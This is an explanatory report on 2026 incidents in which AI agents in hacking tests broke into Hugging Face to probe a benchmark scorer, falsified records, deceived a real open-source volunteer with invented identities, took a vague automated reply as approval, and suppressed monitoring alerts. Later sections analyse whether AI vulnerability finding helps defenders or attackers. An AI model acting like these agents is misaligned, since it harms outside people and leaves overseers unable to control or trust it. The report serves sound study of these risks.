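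OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and moved deeper into its network. About 700 took part before the company shut them out on 13 July. Other agents had earlier broken into a cloud machine rented by a third party, and the agents in the attack used it as a base.

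OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the test, so if the total was 20,000 or more, the 700 that joined the attack were at most 3.5% of them. But among the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined, though some did so only briefly. Whether an agent joined therefore seems to have depended heavily on whether it had met the group. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the agents that found the group usually had tasks they couldn't solve.

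### What the agents were after

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the named flaw. Agents given such a task began looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. Within hours, they worked out the hidden text that would prove success on any task. But they had read the published paper on the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would also check how they obtained the text.

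The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about that check. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 60% of the agents chiefly wanted to understand the scorer or see its code, while about 30% wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts, though the two motives were often hard to tell apart. As far as the investigators could establish, OpenAI had never switched on the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the text they already had.

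Many agents recognised that the attack was not allowed. One wrote in its reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part, another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security). These concerns rarely changed what the agents did. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

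Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the records, all in small tests. They were trying to deceive the scorer, and the investigators found only rare, weak signs that any of them meant to hide from people. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do.

Some of the behaviour is hard to explain as the pursuit of a task. Agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own score and passed their notes to agents with more time left. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs. One agent approved such an experiment only if the volunteer would accept "permadeath", and the volunteer went ahead. Volunteering counts against a drive to survive, at least in individual agents, but an agent that cared only about its own task wouldn't have volunteered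 either. One researcher suggested that the agents were carrying over a habit from training, because OpenAI had trained them to cooperate with other agents in certain cases. The investigation didn't cover training, so nobody outside OpenAI has tested that idea.

The evidence about motive comes mostly from what the agents wrote before they acted, which may not reveal everything that shaped their behaviour. There was far too much of it for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although it was one of the models involved in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it lied to them. They also didn't investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. So the evidence that these agents were mostly trying to beat a scorer is fairly good, but it shows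 little about how far they would have gone if they had needed to.

### Real people as targets

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes what its security staff found after noticing unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. AISI had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

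In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's volunteers, invented several identities and used them to press one volunteer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The volunteer refused to approve the code. The agent also sent harmful files to real people and planted instructions meant to trick other people's AI coding tools. AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that in several cases little except human vigilance had prevented it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI had never seen a clearer example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

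The behaviour varied greatly between models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run out of 35 (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. The 21% figure probably overstates how often Mythos 5 would have started this by itself, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

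AISI concluded that the agents were trying to complete their assigned challenge. Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). Milder forms are common. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI checked sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tests, meaning it tried to achieve the task's goal through a forbidden or out-of-scope action. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

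AISI can't be sure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. An agent may have mistaken a stranger for a character in an exercise, or it may have known the stranger was real and been willing to deceive them. The victim is no better off in either case, but a developer would need a different remedy for each.

### Were the tests to blame?

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Claude models got into the systems of three organisations during Anthropic's own hacking tests, after a mistake left an outside firm's test environment connected to the internet. The faulty test is the best explanation for these incidents, because an agent told to break into a practice network may have taken the real systems for part of it.

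AISI made mistakes too. In a number of its runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond it. OpenAI notes that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but didn't cover what they could do on the open internet. Yet agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. At OpenAI, the impossible tasks help explain why agents looked for another way to pass. But unclear limits don't explain the attack, since many of the agents wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope.

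AISI later tested more directly whether clearer instructions would help. It built a simulation based on the summer's incidents and ran a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in it, again with the filters off. Agents in the simulation could carry out a supply-chain attack, which means hiding malicious code in software that other people will install. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

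Astra often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written the reply. A real refusal might have stopped it, but many companies want agents so that nobody has to be available to answer questions.

Faulty tests therefore made the incidents more likely but don't fully explain them. That explanation is also only partly reassuring, because ordinary users often give vague or impossible instructions too. Suppose the dental practice's office manager asks an agent to fetch an invoice from a supplier's website, but the practice's account there no longer works. A good agent would report the problem, but one that behaves as these did might look for another way in. However, a commercial product would have its safeguards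 switched on, and AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

Other incidents provide little evidence about motive. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened public and non-public files. Meta has also said its systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Neither the NPR article nor the report on the Medicare breach explains what the agents were trying to achieve.

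### Two tests of Astra that disagree

When OpenAI launched Astra, it described the model as its best aligned, meaning the one that most closely follows its users' intentions. OpenAI had used the lessons of the Hugging Face break-in to build a new test, which gives models difficult or impossible tasks without the usual safeguards. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised targets in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. In AISI's simulation, however, Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol.

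Some of the rise AISI measured could reflect skill. AISI counted completed attacks, and Astra is a much better hacker than Sol, so Astra would complete more of them even if it were no more willing to try. But the difference in skill can't explain why OpenAI found no overreach at all, and AISI also reports that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities more often, not just more successfully.

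A more worrying possibility is that OpenAI trained away the specific behaviour it had seen and left the underlying tendency in place. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, takes this view. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, quotes him as saying that the fall to almost zero looks like "whack-a-mole". The two results fit his explanation but don't prove it. But OpenAI also reports that in realistic office and browsing tests, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions, get around controls or take more access than it needed.

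AISI's result also has a weakness, because the model may have noticed that it was in a simulation. That could have made it more reckless, since nobody real could get hurt, or more careful, since somebody was probably watching. Until someone works out which, the 29.2% is a poor estimate of how often Astra would attack real software, but it is still a good reason not to treat OpenAI's 0% as proof that the problem has gone away.

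### Has an agent taken money or computing power for itself?

The Hugging Face agents took computing power without being told to. The rented cloud machine gave them a convenient route to the internet and a place to run programs. They also collected credentials and administrator rights. But they used what they took to work on the scorer, and in their main findings the investigators reported no theft of money and no attempt to set up copies that would keep running after the test.

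In the reported case closest to a drive for resources, a model being trained by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reportedly mined cryptocurrency without being told to. Mining turns processor time into money, so a self-funding agent would need to do something like it. The case doesn't establish a motive, because a model in training tries many actions and may stumble on one that serves no purpose. Stronger evidence would be a model that kept mining when this helped neither its task nor its training score, or that spent the proceeds on keeping itself running.

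Interference with monitoring might also suggest that an agent is protecting itself. According to California's attorney general, OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). An agent might do this to avoid being shut down, but it might also do it because the alerts were interrupting its work.

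The evidence so far supports overreach much better than a drive to survive or grow. The difference matters for replication because an agent that takes only what its task requires has no reason to continue once the task is over, though some tasks may never be over. In Steinhardt's 2023 scenario, an agent told to collect every fact about physics seizes computers because more computing power means more facts. Even if it doesn't value its own survival, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, because that would interrupt the collecting. An agent told to keep a website online indefinitely, with no budget, would have a similar reason to look for free computers.

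The Hugging Face agents took a small step in that direction. Some worked on giving the group more general abilities, such as better internet access, without a clear idea of how these would help. Their runs lasted days at most, so nobody knows whether agents that ran for months would keep accumulating access.

### Missed warnings and a lawsuit

OpenAI had some warning. Its agents were already sending each other unsanctioned messages during training in May. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to an internal system, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage that prompted a security investigation. OpenAI paused some tests, fixed what it had found and allowed experiments to resume on 7 July. Agents began communicating again the next day. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's technical report acknowledges several missed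 signs.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that since the break-in it had strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. AISI has tightened its control of agents' internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an action while a test is running.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly tested dangerous models without proper safeguards and misled the public about them. He claims that the Hugging Face incident was "entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The state wants civil penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports it has published. No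 court has ruled on the allegations.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has acknowledged more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents under test. NPR notes that this is more than OpenAI has disclosed or outside researchers have found. The cases could range from minor rule violations to incidents like the Hugging Face one. If the figure is right, most of the cases that could reveal what drives these agents are still unpublished.

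## Do the same skills help defenders more?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face used credentials they had found exposed on the internet. An agent working for the company could have run the same search, and staff could have cancelled the credentials before anyone used them. Most hacking skills can serve defenders in this way. Xu and colleagues describe the result as a continuous arms race, in which the same abilities improve both attack and defence. Tests of agents as attackers can't show which side is ahead because, as Sperisen and colleagues point out, they leave out what defenders gain from the same models.

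### Why either side might gain more

A company that writes software has the source code, can search it for flaws before release, and needs to fix each flaw only once. If 5,000 dental practices use the same booking software, one fix protects every practice that installs it.

Attackers have an easier goal, though, because they need only one usable flaw. A developer who finds nine flaws out of ten can still lose to an attacker who finds the tenth. A failed attempt does an attacker little harm, as the Cairn campaign showed, and attackers can strike before users install a patch.

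In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked what happens when both sides in a conflict invest more. In several of their models, extra investment favors attackers when overall investment is low and defenders when it is high, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. Better AI should work much like extra investment, since it lets both sides search harder for flaws.

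A simplified example shows how this could happen with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find each flaw with probability $p$, independently of each other. If defenders immediately fix everything they find, attackers end up with an average of $100p(1-p)$ usable flaws. That number peaks at 25, when each side finds half the flaws, and then falls as $p$ rises further because defenders leave fewer flaws for attackers to use.

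The fall in usable flaws depends on how many flaws defenders fix. If they fix only a share $s$ of what they find before attackers strike, attackers have $100p(1-sp)$ usable flaws.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if defenders fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 50 |

The peak comes at $p = 1/(2s)$. If defenders fix half or less of what they find ($s \le 1/2$), $p$ can't go past the peak, so every improvement in searching helps attackers. On these assumptions, defenders gain from better models only if they can also quickly fix what they find.

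Attackers and defenders who use similar models probably don't find flaws independently, because the models will tend to find the same ones. This overlap helps defenders who fix every flaw they find, since few are left that only attackers know about, but it hurts defenders with a backlog, because their unfixed flaws are the ones attackers are most likely to find.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic about defence. They argue that a model usually can't tell whether a request is harmful, because that depends on what the person does with the answer. A persuasive email, for example, could be marketing or phishing. They therefore want most protections placed elsewhere, such as in email filters and browsers, and expect defenders to use AI to strengthen them. As a precedent, they cite earlier tools that find software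 flaws automatically, which they think have helped defenders more than attackers because developers can run them first.

The precedent is good, but it mostly concerns developers who had the staff to act on the results. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that organisations take a long time to adopt new technology, which seems to count against their optimism here. The dental practice is the kind of organisation that adopts it slowly. A criminal with a free tool and a list of targets has no procurement process or old equipment to slow him down.

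### Flaws found, confirmed and fixed

A flaw that an agent reports may not exist, and a real one may stay unpatched for months. Developers tend to announce the number of flaws reported, which is larger than the number that are real or the number that have been patched.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge gives some of the most trustworthy numbers, because the organiser set the test and counted the results. In the August 2025 final, seven teams entered systems that combined language models with conventional analysis tools. DARPA had planted flaws in widely used open-source programs, and the systems had to find and repair them without human help. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws, more than three-quarters of the total, and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs and wrote patches for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

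The systems therefore patched 80% of the planted flaws they found, well above the half that the simple calculation requires. But a patch also has to satisfy the program's maintainers and reach its users, and the contest did not measure whether these patches would.

In autumn 2024, Big Sleep, an agent built by Google's DeepMind and Project Zero teams, found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The developers fixed it before the faulty code reached an official release, so ordinary users never ran it. In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, one that only attackers knew about and were preparing to use. The following month Google announced a first batch of 20 flaws the agent had found in open-source programs. A person at Google checked each report before the company sent it, but Google said the agent had found and reproduced every flaw by itself.

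SQLite's developers confirmed those two flaws by fixing them. Outsiders can't check Google's claim that an attack was about to happen, because it rests on the company's private intelligence. They also can't check Google's account of a case from May 2026, in which Google Threat Intelligence Group found criminals with a zero-day exploit that Google believed they had developed with AI. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, and Google says its discovery of the flaw "may have prevented its use".

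Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest of these efforts. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to around 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could search their own software for flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, including one in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89%. At the time of the announcement, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws.

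Anthropic itself counted the "thousands" of flaws, and the people who checked the sample were working for Anthropic. The share of flaws patched is tiny partly because the company had only just begun to report them, but it still shows how much faster a model can find flaws than people can repair them.

More encouragingly, Mozilla reported later the same month that a single release of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla doesn't sell the model, and it had to confirm the flaws to fix them. Firefox updates itself on most computers, so the fixes would have reached most users quickly. The figure doesn't show how many of the flaws an attacker could have used.

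| Project | Found | Checked by | Patched | Who did the counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, planted flaws | 54 | DARPA | 43 | DARPA |
| AI Cyber Challenge, real flaws | 18 | DARPA and software maintainers | Patches written for 11 | DARPA |
| Big Sleep, first batch | 20 | Google staff | Not given at the time | Google |
| Glasswing, at launch | "Thousands" | Contractors, for 198 reports | Fewer than 1% | Anthropic |
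| Firefox release | 271 | Mozilla | 271 | Mozilla |

### The people who have to read the reports

Much of the world's software depends on programs that a few volunteers maintain, such as curl, which transfers data and runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, used to offer rewards for reports of security flaws. In 2025, only about one report in 20 described a real vulnerability, and many of the rest were plausible but false claims generated by language models. He ended the rewards in January 2026 to remove the incentive to submit bad reports.

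Suppose a report takes two hours to check. The sender may have spent five minutes on it. If one report in 20 is real, maintainers spend $2/0.05 = 40$ hours checking reports for each real flaw. The non-working PHP exploits of October 2026 put the same kind of burden on defenders.

By spring 2026, Stenberg was describing a different problem: a flood of reports that were often good had largely replaced the worthless ones. This is better for security, but someone has to fix each real flaw. The volunteers behind FFmpeg, a program for handling video, had complained about this burden in 2025, after Google's AI reported a flaw in code for playing video from a 1990s computer game. The flaw was real, but they objected that one of the world's richest companies had found it and left unpaid people to fix it.

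Researchers who use agents could do more of the maintainers' work. The AI Cyber Challenge required each system to prove a flaw by supplying an input that triggered it, which filters out most made-up flaws, and it rewarded patches more than discoveries. A maintainer who gets a working demonstration and a proposed fix may only need to review them. But someone still has to judge whether the fix breaks anything else, and adding agents doesn't give that person more time.

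### Are attackers exploiting more flaws?

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares disclosed flaws with those that attackers used. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

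In November, Google said that disclosures and exploits had both nearly doubled between January and August, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human in the loop*. The rise in exploits is smaller when measured against the 2025 average. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* gives an average of 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 and 18 in 2026, an increase of 71%.

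The increase in zero-days depends heavily on one month. Attackers used an average of eight a month in 2025 and 11 a month from January to August 2026, but they used 22 in August. The other seven months averaged about nine or ten. Yearly totals also varied before agents were much of a factor. TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025* gives 100 for 2023, 78 for 2024 and 90 for 2025. The August figure might be the start of a sustained rise, or it might reflect a cluster of unrelated campaigns.

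Known flaws (N-days) account for more of the growth than zero-days do. If the monthly totals include the zero-days, exploitation of N-days rose from about 2.5 a month ($10.5 - 8$) to about seven ($18 - 11$). Google thinks it "possible" that attackers are using language models to turn patches and advisories into exploits. Attackers also used 75 flaws that Google rates as high-risk, about four times as many per month as in 2025, when they used 28 in the whole year. Greig (2026) explains in *Google*, an article for The Record, that attackers can exploit flaws with this rating reliably and usually on a wide scale. Agents that are cheap and can run nonstop would be most useful for exploiting these flaws.

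None of this proves that AI was the cause, because the totals don't record how attackers built their exploits and could have risen for other reasons. Greig reports that many of the disclosures came from a few companies, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink. ilSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte*, an Italian report on the same analysis, notes that automatic numbering can inflate the count. About 5,000 entries concerned the Linux kernel, and Google saw no exploited zero-days among them.

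Disclosures were already rising quickly before 2026. Annual submissions to the US government's vulnerability database rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, or about 29% a year. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were a third higher than a year earlier, barely ahead of the old trend. The doubling by August is harder to explain by that trend, and AI-assisted searching is plausibly part of the reason.

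More disclosures could also lead to more exploitation even if attackers had learned nothing new. Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. The 127 exploited flaws equal about 0.26% of the roughly 48,000 added to the public catalogue in 2025. This rough comparison gives no sign that attackers are exploiting a growing share of disclosed flaws. Google warns that, with only tens of exploited flaws a month, one company's disclosure schedule or a single busy group can shift the total.

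The public figures also leave out some of the defenders' successes. Cloud companies often repair flaws that AI finds in their own services without giving them a catalogue number, and the catalogue has no standard label for flaws found by AI. Half of the flaws that Google thinks AI found let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of the others. Google thinks this is largely because researchers point their agents at critical software.

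One of those discoveries also helped attackers. In early 2026 Hacktron, an AI research agent, found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group was exploiting it within four days of public disclosure, and five more joined within a week. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* reports that Google regards such cases as an early indicator and not yet an established trend. Attackers were rushing to exploit newly disclosed flaws long before AI found any of them.

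Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam gave ITPro two possible explanations for the modest rise in zero-days. Models may not yet be able to find many important new flaws, or attackers may be finding them and keeping them secret. He thinks the second is less likely because so many researchers are looking. A third possibility is that mainly defenders have been able to use the models best at finding new flaws, since Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to those abilities.

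### The patch window

Suppose an attacker needs $e$ days after a patch appears to build an exploit, and an organisation installs the patch after $t$ days. The organisation is exposed for $t - e$ days, or not at all if it installs the patch before the exploit is ready. When exploits took three weeks, a dental practice that patched after 30 days was exposed for nine days. If an exploit takes one day, the same practice is exposed for 29.

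Finding the flaw sooner brings the patch forward, but the 29-day period stays the same length. Faster discovery may even leave the practice with more known holes at any one time. If serious patches rose from one a month to four, it would have about four open holes on an average day instead of about one. The practice still gains something, because each fix removes a flaw that attackers might have found for themselves, and attackers never use most of the flaws that people disclose. But it gains far less than a firm that patches within a day and so has no such period.

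watchTowr's *PaperCut NG/MF Zero-Day* gives a timeline of attacks on the print-management software PaperCut that shows how little time defenders can have to respond. Attackers were already exploiting two zero-days when the company warned its customers on 27 August 2026. On 28 August, PaperCut released a patch, watchTowr's researchers found a way around it, and PaperCut released a second patch. The first attacks reached watchTowr's decoy systems on 30 August.

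SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* reports that someone began a much larger campaign with agents on 31 August. GreyNoise, the security company that investigated it, found that the agents used OpenAI's Codex harness with a DeepSeek model. They broke into at least 440 PaperCut servers at 395 organisations in 48 countries. Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026) reports that the attacker went from an empty workspace to the first real victim in under four hours, and at one point breached 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

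A customer who installed the second patch on the day it came out, and hadn't already been attacked, was protected about three days before this campaign began. One who waited 30 days would have been exposed to it for nearly four weeks. Many customers had to upgrade before they could patch. Help Net Security's *Attackers plant remote access tools on compromised PaperCut servers* (2026) reports that 47% of the roughly 2,500 installations that the security company Huntress tracks ran versions too old to have a patch.

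The PaperCut case is also ambiguous evidence about AI, because attackers knew about the flaws before the agents' campaign began and at least some of them worked by hand. watchTowr saw one operator notice that an attempt had failed, spend 52 minutes fixing it and try again, then browse through files, pausing to read them. The agents probably increased the speed of the attacks and the number of victims, but a good script can also attack 11 servers in 26 seconds. The agents also had limited success, collecting passwords or other credentials from 280 victims but gaining full control of the network at only 12 organisations, about 3% of the total.

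A late patch also doesn't remove attackers who have already broken in. After attackers exploited two zero-days in Citrix's NetScaler equipment in September, Charles Carmakal of Google's Mandiant unit advised customers to look for intruders before patching. The practice would also have to look for intruders, and nobody there knows how.

Owners can avoid some windows. When a cloud company repairs its own service, every customer gets the fix at once. Automatic updates bring $t$ down to a day or two. An owner can also take a system off the open internet, as PaperCut told its customers to do before it had a patch.

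Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, give a theoretical reason to prefer such measures. They are economists at the US Federal Reserve, writing in a personal capacity, and they model attackers and defenders who both keep getting better AI. In their model, deleting a dangerous feature prevents attacks through that feature however capable attackers become, while detection loses value as attackers improve, so defenders have to keep spending to restore it. Nagaraj and Lee also find that organisations spend too little on prevention, because some of the benefit goes to others the infection would have spread to. That would justify rules or subsidies for organisations like the practice.

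Their numbers are only illustrative, and some of the conclusions follow directly from the assumptions. One assumption is that review can't stop an irreversible action in time. That fits a theft of patient records that takes seconds, but a watchful defender has several chances to stop an intrusion that takes hours. The distinction between prevention and detection is still useful, because the practice can switch off a page it doesn't need far more easily than it can watch its network at night.

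### Who should get the strongest models first?

Glasswing rests on the idea that defenders should have a head start, but its value depends on how long it lasts and how quickly defenders can use it. In a later comparison, AISI found open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones on hacking tasks. Many researchers, including Google's Project Zero, give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. If the maker uses all 90 days and the customer takes another 30 to install the patch, closing the flaw takes about four months. Defenders with a four-month lead would then close only the flaws they found at the very start, while those with seven months could keep searching for about three months and still finish in time.

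Early access helps defenders, but it would help much more if flaws were repaired faster. If software makers needed 30 days to fix a flaw and customers needed a week to install the fix, defenders with a four-month lead could use most of that time to search for flaws.

There is also a practical argument for basing access on who the user is. A company testing its own network sends much the same requests as a criminal, and the GTG-1002 attackers got help by posing as security testers. Refusing all such requests would deprive defenders of a useful tool, but attackers benefit if a model accepts every claim of authorisation. Checking a customer's identity once avoids some of these errors, although attackers can steal a trusted customer's account.

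Restricting the strongest model does nothing about attacks that don't need it, which is a serious limitation. Sperisen and colleagues used only widely available models in their re-test, and the PaperCut and Cairn attackers seem to have done the same. Restriction can still delay attacks that need the strongest model, such as those that depend on a supply of new zero-days, and faster patching can't stop these attacks.

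Narayanan and Kapoor object to restriction more generally. They think policies that limit who can have powerful AI are hard to enforce and leave society more fragile, because everyone then depends on a few companies. Nagaraj and Lee's model suggests a related danger. If most defenders rely on the same AI system, they will tend to miss the same flaws, and an attacker using a different system may find them. Agents also add new software that needs protecting. Google counted more than 1,500 flaws disclosed in AI-related software in the first eight months of 2026, half of them in frameworks for running agents, though attackers have so far exploited only a handful.

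Which defenders get early access also matters. Glasswing's best-known partners are companies that already have large security teams. Starting with them protects many people because their software runs on billions of devices, and the Linux Foundation's membership extends the benefit to some open-source projects. But a local developer who wrote a booking site for one dental practice is unlikely to get early access. When a comparable open-weight model is released, that developer and the attackers will get it on the same day, and the attackers will probably use it sooner.

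DARPA took a more open approach and had the finalists in its challenge release their systems as free software. Attackers can download them too, but the systems need a program's source code and much of what they do is repair flaws, so they are more useful to the code's owners. These tools would help the local developer only if someone had time to run them and install the fixes.
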